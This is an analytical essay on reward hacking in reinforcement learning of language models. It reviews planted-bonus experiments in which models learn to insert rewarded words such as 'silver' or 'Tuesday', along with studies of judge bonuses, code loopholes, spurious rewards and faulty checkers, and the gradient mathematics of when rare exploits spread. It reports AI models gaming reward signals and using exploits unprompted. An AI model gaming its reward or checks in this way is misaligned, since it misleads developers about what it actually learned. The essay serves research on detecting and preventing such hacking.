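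The failure of the defence is less surprising once the rewards are calculated. Suppose the rule became a tenth condition with the same value as the others, and $w$ is still 0.3. Breaking the rule then lowers a text's reward by 0.07, while including "silver" raises it by 0.30. Often "silver" brings no further reduction, because a text about exercise that says "improve", "have" or "cardiovascular" has already broken the rule. The new condition therefore reduced the gain from the exploit only slightly, and for many texts not at all, so a gap remained between the reward and the intention. A rule that gave zero reward to any text with "silver" would have removed that gain.

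This explains why the exploit survived but not why it accelerated. Li's explanation for the acceleration is plausible, but Li gives no step count for the run, so one can't compare the effect with the differences in the table. Prime Intellect draws a modest lesson that seems right, which is that before adding a check against a known exploit, one should find out whether the model can still do well on the task with the check in place.

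### Telling the model not to

Li also varied the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the prompt. The model received either no system message, one forbidding it to write about metals or metallic colours, or one permitting it to optimise for any scoring patterns. A control run had no bonus. The table gives the step of takeoff, which Li defines as the point where the share of texts containing "silver" rises above half and stays there.

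| System message | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring pattern | 51 | no takeoff in 100 steps |

At both model sizes, the exploit appeared soonest in the model instructed to avoid metals. Li suggests that mentioning metals makes related words such as "silver" more likely, and that small models handle the "do not" less reliably than the topic. If so, the message speeds up the exploit by raising the starting rate of "silver". This would be easy to check by counting how often the untrained model writes "silver" with and without the message, but Li does not report that count. Another useful test would be a message that mentions metals without forbidding them.

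The permissive message sped up the exploit in the smaller model and apparently suppressed it in the larger one. This is hard to interpret because there may be only one run for each combination of model size and message. The 23-step gap between no message and the ban at 1B is larger than the spread among the three flat tasks, but the 13-step gap at 3B is not.

Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that the larger model hacks more slowly. It says this supports its general explanation because a larger model has more capacity for gradients. Without a system message, the difference between the models was two steps.

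### Variance at takeoff, and changes in other words

In the last set of runs, Li tracked how much the hidden reward varied within each group of rollouts. At first almost no texts contained "silver", and the variance was near zero. The word then spread to about half of the texts in roughly 20 steps, and the variance rose with it. Once nearly every text contained the word, the variance fell back to zero. In every run with an exploit, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of the texts contained the word.

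Part of this is true by definition, as Li acknowledges. If a share $p$ of the texts contain the word, the variance of a yes-or-no reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half, and takeoff is when the word passes one half. At 34% the variance is already 0.224, against a maximum of 0.25. The variance peaking at takeoff therefore confirms that the bonus behaved as the formula requires, but isn't independent evidence about causes. The peak also isn't much use as an alarm, because half the texts have the word by then. A monitor would have to catch the rise during the 20 steps before the peak.

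Li also tracked a list of other words in the forest stories, and nine of them shifted by more than five percentage points in the "Tuesday" run. "Iron" gained 20 points, "seven" 12, "river" and "whisper" 10 each, "ocean" 8, and "midnight" and "sword" 7 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. A day of the week doesn't fit easily into a dreamy fairy tale, and Li thinks the model switched to stories that were more like adventures, with specific details, where "Tuesday" could plausibly occur. The "copper" run produced almost no such changes, since a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit into the story the model was already telling.

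The results suggest that the vocabulary shifted towards the story in which the rewarded word could appear. Iron and rivers fit such a story but are not related in meaning to "Tuesday", so Prime Intellect's summary of a change "around that word's semantic family" does not seem to fit. Training raises the probability of whole texts, so words that tend to accompany the rewarded word also become more likely. Li reports no comparison run without the bonus, so some of the drift may have other causes. If the effect is real, unexplained changes in vocabulary could help developers notice an exploit they are not looking for.

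### Competing gradients

Li calls the common explanation "competing gradients". Reinforcement learning gives the model very little information per rollout, so the model can learn only a little at each step, and the parts of the reward compete to shape what it learns. While the visible task provides strong and consistent guidance, the model learns little from the hidden reward. Once the visible score is saturated, out of reach or flat for some other reason, the model learns whatever else still raises the reward, however small or arbitrary.

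From this, Li derives three conditions for exploitation. The hidden reward must vary among the rollouts in a batch. Before training, the model must have a nonzero chance of producing the rewarded feature. And the gradient from the visible reward must not dominate the combined gradient.

The policy gradient already implies the first two, so only the third is specific to this account, and it is the least precise. Li doesn't say how large the visible gradient must be to count as dominant. Li also measured the variance of the two rewards but not their gradients. In the run with nine conditions, "silver" took over even though the model was improving steadily at the task. A defender could reply that the visible gradient was no longer dominant by then, but without a measurement, they could say the same after any outcome.

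The budget comparison fits less well if Li used the trainer's default advantage, because the visible and hidden parts of the reward are then added together, and variation in the visible score takes nothing away from the bonus. That variation can still obscure the bonus with noise, or favour texts that happen to lack the word. The comparison fits better when the trainer divides by the standard deviation, because the two parts then share one denominator.

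### The reward gap in these experiments

Prime Intellect concludes that the research "reframes" reward hacking from a specification problem to a problem of gradient dynamics. The experiments don't fully support this, because every run had a planted flaw. They can show that a flaw's effect depends on other conditions, but not that exploitation happens without a flaw.

The company's stronger claim is that the same reward function, with the same gap between proxy and intention, can lead to very different behaviour. The difficulty runs are odd evidence for this because Li changed the reward function in them. A defender of the misspecification account could argue that the all-or-nothing score is a worse specification, since it gives no credit for partial progress, and that its early exploit supports the older view. Only the system messages leave the reward exactly as it was, and their results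 are the least consistent. The forest stories are better evidence. The flaw had the same form each time, a bonus for one irrelevant word, but the time to exploitation ranged from 11 steps to more than 100 across words that the model wrote more or less often.

Prime Intellect, which published the experiments, has a commercial interest in the result. It rents out training by the GPU-hour, according to its *Getting Started*, and the post reporting the experiments also launches a programme to draw researchers to its platform. The company advises customers to use tasks of moderate difficulty with varied scores, which Li's findings also support. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they are unusually cheap to check because the company released the environment, backdoor-ifeval-all, and offered free runs on the 1B model. The word, the conditions and the other settings are adjustable parameters.

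One early user of the programme adapted the design to imitate the goblin references that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, and got goblin-themed language even in unrelated contexts. This extends the method to a new theme but does not repeat the comparisons of difficulty or starting rate, which most need more runs.

### Planted rewards in other models

The closest independent experiment used a different model, different tasks and a language-model judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions. One judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and a second added 0.5 if it found a planted feature. The feature was a set of specific words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The four features and two tasks made eight settings,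 and the model exploited the bonus in six.

Specific words, the nearest equivalent of "silver", took over in both tasks, with onset at step 116 for instruction following and step 91 for health. Onset here is the point at which two measures had passed their thresholds: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. The step numbers are therefore not directly comparable with Li's, but the result shows that a bonus for arbitrary words can take over outside the Llama family. Training with the word bonus also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 27.3, while training without a planted bonus raised it to 33.3.

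The two settings without exploitation were blessings in instruction following and the format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare and that the model would have found them with longer training. They did not test this, so the two cases are equally consistent with Prime Intellect's claim that rare exploits just take longer to find and with a minimum frequency below which models don't find them in practice.

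Wang and colleagues' data on timing suggest that the intended reward may suppress a hidden feature, leave it alone or even reinforce it, depending on which answers the feature tends to appear in. "Competing gradients" describes only the first case. For each exploited feature, they took the first 60 steps, before any takeoff, and compared the odds of finding it in answers that did well on the task with the odds in answers that did badly. Specific words and blessings were about equally common in both, with odds ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, and took off between steps 68 and 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers, and it did not take off until steps 460 and 478. Six runs are few for a correlation, but the order stayed the same when they varied the size of the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. Li's design could hardly have shown this effect, because "silver" has no connection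 with the conditions of the exercise task apart from the rule against "v".

Exploits in code have been harder to obtain. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole, but its attempt to get Qwen 3 models to exploit them mostly failed. Some exploits were hardly more difficult than writing "silver", such as putting a certain string in a comment, and the problem descriptions contained hints. Even so, in the training run EleutherAI shows, the measure of hacking grew five times more slowly than the reward, and some of the measure's growth came from honest but faulty attempts that passed weak tests.

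Part of the difference may lie in the model family. EleutherAI fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of a new set. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

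## Why does it matter how much the feature varies at the start?

The planted words spread sooner when the model already wrote them occasionally. The judge-fooling patterns that Lyu and colleagues' small model hardly ever produced did not spread at all. A model with a single parameter reproduces this behavior and can be solved exactly.

Suppose the policy makes only one decision, whether to include the hidden feature. It includes the feature with probability

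$$p = \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ is the logit, the only parameter that training can change. At $\theta = 0$ the feature appears in half of the responses, and at $\theta = -5.8$ in about 0.3% of them. A response with the feature earns $w$, a response without it earns nothing, and nothing else in the reward varies. The expected reward is then $wp$. Since the derivative of $\sigma(\theta)$ is $p(1-p)$, the gradient is

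$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,(wp) = w\,p(1-p).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the feature's variance, so the gradient is that variance times the bonus, and it is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$. For "copper", which started at $p=0.31\%$, the gradient is about 80 times smaller than it would be at $p=0.5$ with the same bonus.

The policy gradient gives the same product. A response with the feature has an advantage of $w(1-p)$, and its log-probability changes with $\theta$ at the rate $1-p$. For a response without the feature, the two numbers are $-wp$ and $-p$. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

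$$p\cdot w(1-p)(1-p) \;+\; (1-p)\cdot(-wp)(-p) \;=\; w\,p(1-p).$$

Responses with the feature contribute a share $1-p$ of this total. At the start of training, about one response in 320 contains "copper", so 99.7% of the gradient comes from those responses.

### Three growth laws

How long a rare feature takes to spread depends on how the trainer turns the gradient into a step. If $\theta$ simply follows the gradient with a learning rate $\eta$, then $d\theta/dt = \eta w\,p(1-p)$. Converting from $\theta$ to $p$ brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ again:

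$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta w\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Solving this gives the time from a starting rate $p_0$ to one half:

$$T = \frac{1}{\eta w}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

For small $p_0$ the term $1/p_0$ dominates, so a feature that is half as common takes about twice as long.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, changes the law. The bonus cancels and $\theta$ moves at the rate $\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

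$$T = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1-2p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

This grows like $1/\sqrt{p_0}$, so halving the starting rate lengthens the wait by about 40%.

If instead $\theta$ rises by the same amount at every step, the time is $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$. This grows only like $\log(1/p_0)$, so halving the starting rate adds a fixed number of steps. Adam, a common optimiser that divides the gradient by a running measure of its recent size, can come close to equal steps when the feature is the main thing that varies.

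As a rough comparison, the planted word "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half the stories, while "midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18.

| How $\theta$ moves | Time to one half, for small $p$ | Predicted ratio, "copper" to "midnight" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | like $1/p$ | 4.7 |
| Advantages divided by their standard deviation | like $1/\sqrt{p}$ | 2.3 |
| Steps of fixed size | like $\log(1/p)$ | 1.4 |
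| Observed | | 2.5 |

The observed ratio is closest to the law for divided advantages, but two runs are weak evidence. If the rate for "copper" comes from two stories out of 640, as the percentages suggest, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 1.1%. Over that range, the plain-gradient law predicts ratios from about 35 down to 1.4. Chance differences between runs could also change either step count by ten or more. Other pairs of words don't fit the same law. "Midnight" took 1.6 times as long as "forgotten", close to the 1.7 that fixed steps predict, while "Tuesday" took more than 2.2 times as long as "copper", a steeper rise than any of the laws predicts. Prime Intellect's default trainer also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its settings would suggest a different law from the one that fits best.

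The laws also depend on treating the policy as a single logit. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed a policy that can change its response probabilities directly, with a penalty for moving far from the previous step. The success rate $\rho$ on a prompt then grows as

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho(1-\rho)\,\omega(\rho),$$

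where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The weight $\omega$ is 1 for plain advantages and $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$ for GRPO. The equation contains $\rho(1-\rho)$ once, where the one-logit model has its square. Plain advantages therefore give a time that grows like $\log(1/p)$, and the predicted ratio for the two words falls from 4.7 to 1.4. With GRPO's weight it falls to 1.1. Both models agree that a rarer feature takes longer, but they disagree widely on how much longer.

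### The chance of sampling the feature

All these laws assume the trainer knows the exact gradient. A real trainer estimates it from rollouts, and the probability that at least one of $n$ rollouts contains the feature is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Starting rate | Chance in a group of 8 | Chance in a batch of 128 | Average number of batches until the first appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56% ("midnight") | 11.8% | 87% | 1.2 |
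| 0.31% ("copper") | 2.5% | 33% | 3 |
| 0.16% ("Tuesday") | 1.3% | 19% | 5 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.08% | 1.3% | 79 |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.013% | 7,800 |

These figures cast some doubt on Prime Intellect's description of the slow early phase as a "search". If the measured rates are right, the untrained model would write "Tuesday" about once every five steps, or about 20 times in a 100-step run. The wait for the word's first appearance would then explain only a few steps of the delay, and most of the delay would come from how little each appearance changes the policy. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 responses or less often, the wait for a first appearance can take up most of a short run.

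Only mixed groups change the policy. *PATS* (2026), a paper on supporting agents during training, gives the probability that a group of $n$ is mixed as $1-(1-p)^n-p^n$. This probability is highest at $p = 1/2$, where 99.2% of groups of eight are mixed.

Small groups also weaken the case for the $1/\sqrt{p}$ law, which requires groups large enough that most of them contain the feature. When one response in a group of eight has the feature and the bonus is 1, the standard deviation is 0.331, and with divided advantages the push on $\theta$ equals that standard deviation. If the feature is rare, a fraction of about $8p$ of the groups contain one such response, so the average push is about $2.6p$, which is proportional to $p$, as with the plain gradient, rather than to $\sqrt{p}$. With groups of eight, the one-logit model therefore predicts that "copper" takes about 4.4 times as long as "midnight",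 even with divided advantages. Division still speeds up training, since with $w$ at 0.3 and nothing else varying, the plain average push would be about $0.26p$, a tenth as large.

More rollouts help training find rare features in two ways. First, a larger batch is more likely to contain the feature. A batch of 1,024 would have a 96% chance of containing "copper" at least once, compared with 33% for a batch of 128, so fewer steps pass without any information about the bonus. This is most of the benefit with plain advantages, because the average push hardly depends on group size. Second, with divided advantages, the average push on a very rare feature grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n-1}$, where $n$ is the group size, so it is three times as large in groups of 64 as in groups of eight.

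Developers usually add rollouts to find rare correct answers. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* that extra rollouts help only where they can reveal differences in reward. A loophole creates such differences too, so extra rollouts should also make rare exploits easier to find.

The same probably applies to methods that give rare successes extra weight. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. It solved about 2.5% of them at the start and about 80% after training with extra weight on hard prompts, compared with 74% under GRPO and other standard weightings. On two mathematics datasets where the model started at 30 to 40%, the weighting made no clear difference. They did not study exploits, but if the only rewarded response to a hard prompt is one that exploits a flaw in the grader, the extra weight would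 go to that response.

### Bounds for language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound that extends the idea from one logit to a full language model. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the expected reward on a prompt $x$, and let STD be the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses to that prompt. Then

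$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\cdot \text{STD}^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how much a small change in the parameters can change the model's next-token logits. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the model chooses each token through a softmax, as ordinary language models do. The level of the reward doesn't matter, so a prompt whose likely responses are all equally bad gives as little gradient as one whose likely responses are all equally good.

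The proof splits the responses by whether their reward lies more than $c$ from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the responses farther away than $c$ have a total probability of at most $\text{STD}^2/c^2$, so they add at most $4L\gamma\,\text{STD}^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The remaining responses have rewards within $c$ of the average and add at most $2L\gamma c$. Setting $c = \text{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $\text{STD}^{2/3}$, and their sum is the bound.

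The bound is loose. If a feature becomes a thousand times rarer, the gradient in the one-logit model shrinks a thousandfold, while the bound shrinks only tenfold. It is also only an upper bound, so high variance does not guarantee a large gradient. A reward can vary a great deal for reasons the policy cannot influence.

In the appendix, Razin and colleagues derive a sharper result for a simple linear classifier that initially gives all wrong labels the same probability. With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, reinforcement learning takes time of at least order $1/\text{STD}^2$ to make the correct label the most likely one. For a yes-or-no reward, $\text{STD}^2$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the bound again follows the $1/p$ law. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on correct examples, takes time of at most order $\log(1/\text{STD})$.

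In experiments that trained GPT-2 and T5 models on seven text-generation datasets, three of the datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and how much its average reward changed during training was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

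To test whether such correlations arose only because the trainer had not sampled any good responses, Razin and colleagues ran further experiments on classification tasks with few possible outputs, where they could compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the low-variance inputs, while supervised fine-tuning reached one quickly. More rollouts would not have solved this problem, since the exact gradient is what an unlimited number of rollouts would give.

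Changing the optimiser's settings did not help much either. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little variation still contributes almost nothing compared with prompts that vary more. On NarrativeQA, the final training reward was 0.10 at the default learning rate and lower at 10, 100 and 1,000 times that rate. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. Fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled examples for 40% of the usual steps was enough to reach 96% of the full result.

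A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, closed this gap for exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They showed that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow fast. The time until the expected reward rises by a given amount is at least of order

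$$\bigl(\text{average initial reward variance}\bigr)^{-1/3},$$

where the average runs over the training prompts. The constants depend on the length of the output, the model's Jacobian, the required gain and the strength of any KL penalty. The result holds for general language models and for any reward whose rise one wants to time, including the intended one. The guaranteed delay is modest, since a thousandfold drop in variance lengthens it only tenfold.

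Two further theorems assume a simpler policy that has a separate logit for every response. The first shows that training can still be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks all responses correctly, if it gives the likely responses nearly equal scores. Training with a far less accurate reward model can raise the intended reward in time of order $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of some good response $y$. The second shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because the same scores may vary widely over one policy's responses and hardly at all over another's.

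The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and reward models with different accuracy and variance. After one pass through the data, initial variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the intended reward. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which was a perfectly accurate reward that the researchers had compressed to lower its variance. High variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward is accurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every starting policy, but because it was inaccurate, the intended reward did not rise to match.

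### Applying the bounds to hidden rewards

Neither paper by Razin and colleagues deals with planted words or fooled judges, so applying their theorems to hidden rewards is an inference. The mathematics allows it because the proofs don't depend on where the reward comes from, as Razin and colleagues note in the 2025 paper.

Take the combined reward from the exercise task, $(1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden}$. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is the sum of a gradient from the visible part and one from the hidden part. The 2023 bound applies to each separately, so the hidden part can add at most

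$$6L\gamma\,\bigl(w\sqrt{p(1-p)}\bigr)^{2/3}.$$

If the policy almost never produces a feature, a bonus for that feature has almost no direct effect on the expected update, however well the policy scores on the visible part of the reward.

The 2025 result on training time doesn't carry over as easily, because it depends on the variance of the whole reward. If the texts differ in how many visible conditions they meet, that variance is high and the theorem doesn't guarantee a delay. The theorem applies most directly when the visible score doesn't vary between texts, for example because the model has already mastered the task or fails it every time.

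The results on supervised fine-tuning fit what Lyu and colleagues found when they put judge-fooling patterns into a model's training examples. Supervised training can make a rare behaviour common much faster than reinforcement learning, because the time it needs grows only with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour is. A few exploits in the supervised data could therefore supply the initial variation that reinforcement learning alone would take very long to build up.

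### A reward with no variance

A more detailed reward can still give no gradient. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, measured this on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks in which hidden tests decide whether a repair works. A natural way to give partial credit is to reward the share of failing tests that the agent makes pass. In two-thirds of the 48 tasks they examined, only one test was failing, so this share was the same as the pass-or-fail reward. On the remaining third, all 156 rollouts from a 30-billion-parameter policy scored zero, so the finer reward had no variance in this sample and gave no gradient.

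Partial credit was part of the intended reward here, but the same arithmetic applies to a loophole. Li and Shi recommend this kind of measurement before training, since it takes only a few rollouts from the untrained policy.

However, a few rollouts are not enough to show that a hidden feature can't be exploited. If a feature appears in none of 156 stories, the 95% upper limit on its average rate is still about 1.9%, which is higher than the starting rate of "midnight". A sample of that size would miss "midnight" about 9% of the time and "copper" about 62% of the time, although both words took over in training. Having a 95% chance of seeing a feature with rate $p$ at least once takes about $3/p$ rollouts, or roughly 1,900 for "Tuesday".

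Li and Shi also built a task in which an agent could write to a protected file only after reading an access file and requesting permission. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt. All the methods that relied on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero, including one with a bonus for reading that file, because training could not use the bonus until the behaviour appeared. Adding a single demonstration during training led to perfect success on new instances.

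The opposite happened when the rewarded behaviour was common. On another set of software-repair tasks, an 8-billion-parameter agent solved almost nothing, so the outcome reward was flat. Li and Shi added rewards for actions such as running tests and editing files, and penalties for actions such as repeating a failed command. Productive actions per episode rose over training to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, but stayed near 1.5 with the outcome reward alone. Some of this rise was in actions that the added reward directly targeted. Still, it shows that a secondary reward can change a policy while the main task gives no gradient, provided that the policy already shows the rewarded behaviour some of the time.

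### Features that become common during training

The one-logit model leaves out a way for rare features to grow, because in that model $\theta$ affects nothing but the feature. In a language model, all responses share parameters, so training on one changes the probability of others. Shang and colleagues give the full equation for policies in which each response $y$ has a vector of features $\phi(y)$:

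$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

The term with $\pi(y)$ is the direct effect of $y$'s own reward, and it vanishes when $y$ is rare. The sum is the effect of all the other responses, each weighted by how much it resembles $y$, and it can still be nonzero when $y$ is rare.

Suppose an exploit $y$ has a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1, and a good response $z$ has a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.5. Suppose also that all feature vectors have length 1 and the vectors for $y$ and $z$ have an inner product of 0.5. The direct effect on the exploit's logit is then 0.000001, while the effect through $z$ is 0.05, or 50,000 times as large. The exploit gains probability if its logit rises faster than the average over the policy's responses. Training on the intended task could therefore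 make the exploit here common enough for its own reward to matter.

Shang and colleagues' guarantee for errors on rare responses does not rule out such growth, because the starting probability it permits shrinks by a factor of $e^{10B^2T}$, where $T$ is the length of training and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. With $B=1$, each additional unit of training time divides this probability by about 22,000.

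In the forest stories, "iron" became more common in the run that rewarded only "Tuesday", which may be a small example of this effect. If the scorer had also rewarded "iron", the word's starting rate would have understated how soon that bonus could take effect. Training on the intended task can likewise raise a feature that was absent at first, so a feature with low initial variance can still be exploited later. A developer who measures the variance only before training would miss this. Repeating the measurement on the rollouts that training already produces would catch it with little extra work, at least for features the developer knows to look for.

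## What does it mean for the policy to control the feature?

Training cannot exploit a hidden reward if its variation between rollouts comes from something the policy cannot affect, even when that variation is large.

Two rollouts can differ in hidden reward because their prompts differ, because their responses differ, or because the scorer is noisy and would not give the same response the same score twice. Let $H$ be the hidden reward of a rollout. Let $h(x,y)$ be the average hidden reward that response $y$ to prompt $x$ would get over many scorings, and let $\bar h(x)$ be the average of $h(x,y)$ over the policy's responses to that prompt. The law of total variance then gives

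$$\operatorname{Var}(H) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\bigl(\bar h(x)\bigr)}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_y(h(x,y))\bigr]}_{\text{response}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(H\mid x,y)\bigr]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Only the response part can produce an expected gradient. The noise drops out because the policy gradient multiplies each score by a direction that depends only on the text, so on average one can replace $H$ with $h(x,y)$. The prompt part drops out because $\bar h(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and subtracting such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. What remains is

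$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y\bigl[\,(h(x,y)-\bar h(x))\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\bigr].$$

If the response part is zero, $h(x,y)$ equals $\bar h(x)$ for every response the policy produces, and the whole expression is zero.

### Three bonuses with the same variance

Suppose the trainer has many prompts like the one about exercise, and the scorer secretly adds 1 to the reward of half of all rollouts. It could add the bonus whenever the prompt mentions a sport, as half of the prompts do. It could instead flip a fair coin for each rollout, or add the bonus whenever the response contains the word "morning", which the policy writes in half of its responses to every prompt. The variance of the bonus is 1/4 in all three cases.

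| Bonus for | Prompt part | Response part | Noise part | What the group mean leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sport in the prompt | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| A coin flip | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | differences unrelated to the text |
| "Morning" in the text | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | differences that follow the word |

All eight rollouts in a group have the same prompt, so either all of them get the sport bonus or none do, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes the bonus. Subtracting the mean of the whole batch instead would leave advantages of about ±0.5, but all responses to a prompt would share the same advantage, so their contributions to the gradient would cancel on average.

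With the coin flip, subtracting the group mean removes only the average level of the bonus. If four of eight texts get the bonus, those four have an advantage of +0.5 and the other four have −0.5. The update is as large as any other, and it raises the probability of whatever the four texts with the bonus happened to contain. A developer who saw only the rewards could not distinguish this case from the "morning" case, because the number of bonuses in a group of eight follows the same distribution in both.

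In the one-logit model, let the logit set the probability that the policy writes "morning", and suppose training uses plain advantages, batches of 128 and a small learning rate $\eta$. The word bonus at first raises the logit by $0.25\,\eta$ per step. The coin flip moves it by about $0.022\,\eta$ per step, up as often as down. After 100 steps, the word bonus has moved the logit by about $25\,\eta$ and the coin flip by only about $0.22\,\eta$, because the typical sum of random steps grows with the square root of their number. Training can therefore exploit the word bonus but not the other two.

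Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested something close to this contrast. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and corrupted a checker that was otherwise exact. When they flipped its verdicts at random, training mostly took longer and reached a similar accuracy. When the checker instead accepted any answer with a certain keyword, the damage was lasting. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports that accuracy was 85.6% with the exact checker, levelled off at 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With "python", the model didn't just insert the word but changed how it answered, writing Python-like code and then making up the code's output.

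Egashira and colleagues also mention an error in the prompt part. If a checker rejects every answer to questions from one domain, the model gets no useful signal from those questions and stops improving in that domain.

Gupta and Joshi explain why random errors do so little harm. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the answer looks like. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ more than a wrong one on average. Subtracting the group mean removes the reward they share, so the errors weaken the useful signal without changing its direction. At $\rho^+=\rho^-=1/2$, the reward is random regardless of whether the answer is right, and a model should learn nothing from it.

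### Training on coin flips

However, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model did improve when trained on such a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Setting the probability of a reward of 1 to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 also led to gains of 15 to 20 points. A probability of 0 changed nothing, because every response in a group then gets the same reward and GRPO has no signal to learn from. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

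This suggests that something other than the expected policy gradient moved the model in a consistent direction. It is not exploitation, because no policy can raise its average reward above one half when a coin flip determines the reward.

Part of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, which it could not run. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on coin flips raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about ten percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

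Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, the rule by which GRPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. The trainer often takes several steps on the same rollouts, and a token in a rewarded response stops gaining once its probability has risen by a set fraction, commonly 20%. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06. A token at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. When rewards are coin flips, increases and decreases in probability would otherwise balance, but clipping favours what the model already tends to write.

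Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Two of them allowed only one step per batch, so the limit never applied. The runs without clipping showed no reliable gain over 650 steps, though with other random seeds some improved and some declined. In the 2025 version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in a February 2026 revision they give clipping as the explanation.

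Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied in 2025 that the algorithm was at fault. Under a random reward all policies are equally good, so the true gradient is zero, and an algorithm that follows it should leave accuracy flat. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under RLoo, which subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts and does no clipping, and under REBEL, which fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. Under GRPO and PPO, which both clip, accuracy could rise or fall a lot. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. They then tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two options with the same average reward, and it drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. Plain REINFORCE showed no such tendency.

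Dividing by the standard deviation can't cause a drift here by itself, although Oertell and colleagues blame heuristics such as clipping and normalisation together. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and coin flips don't depend on the texts, so each text's advantage averages zero with or without the division. That holds for the first step on a fresh batch, but later steps reuse the same coin flips on a policy that those flips have already changed, so clipping and other second-order effects can matter. Fontana and colleagues also show that the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients, can carry the policy beyond the clipping limit.

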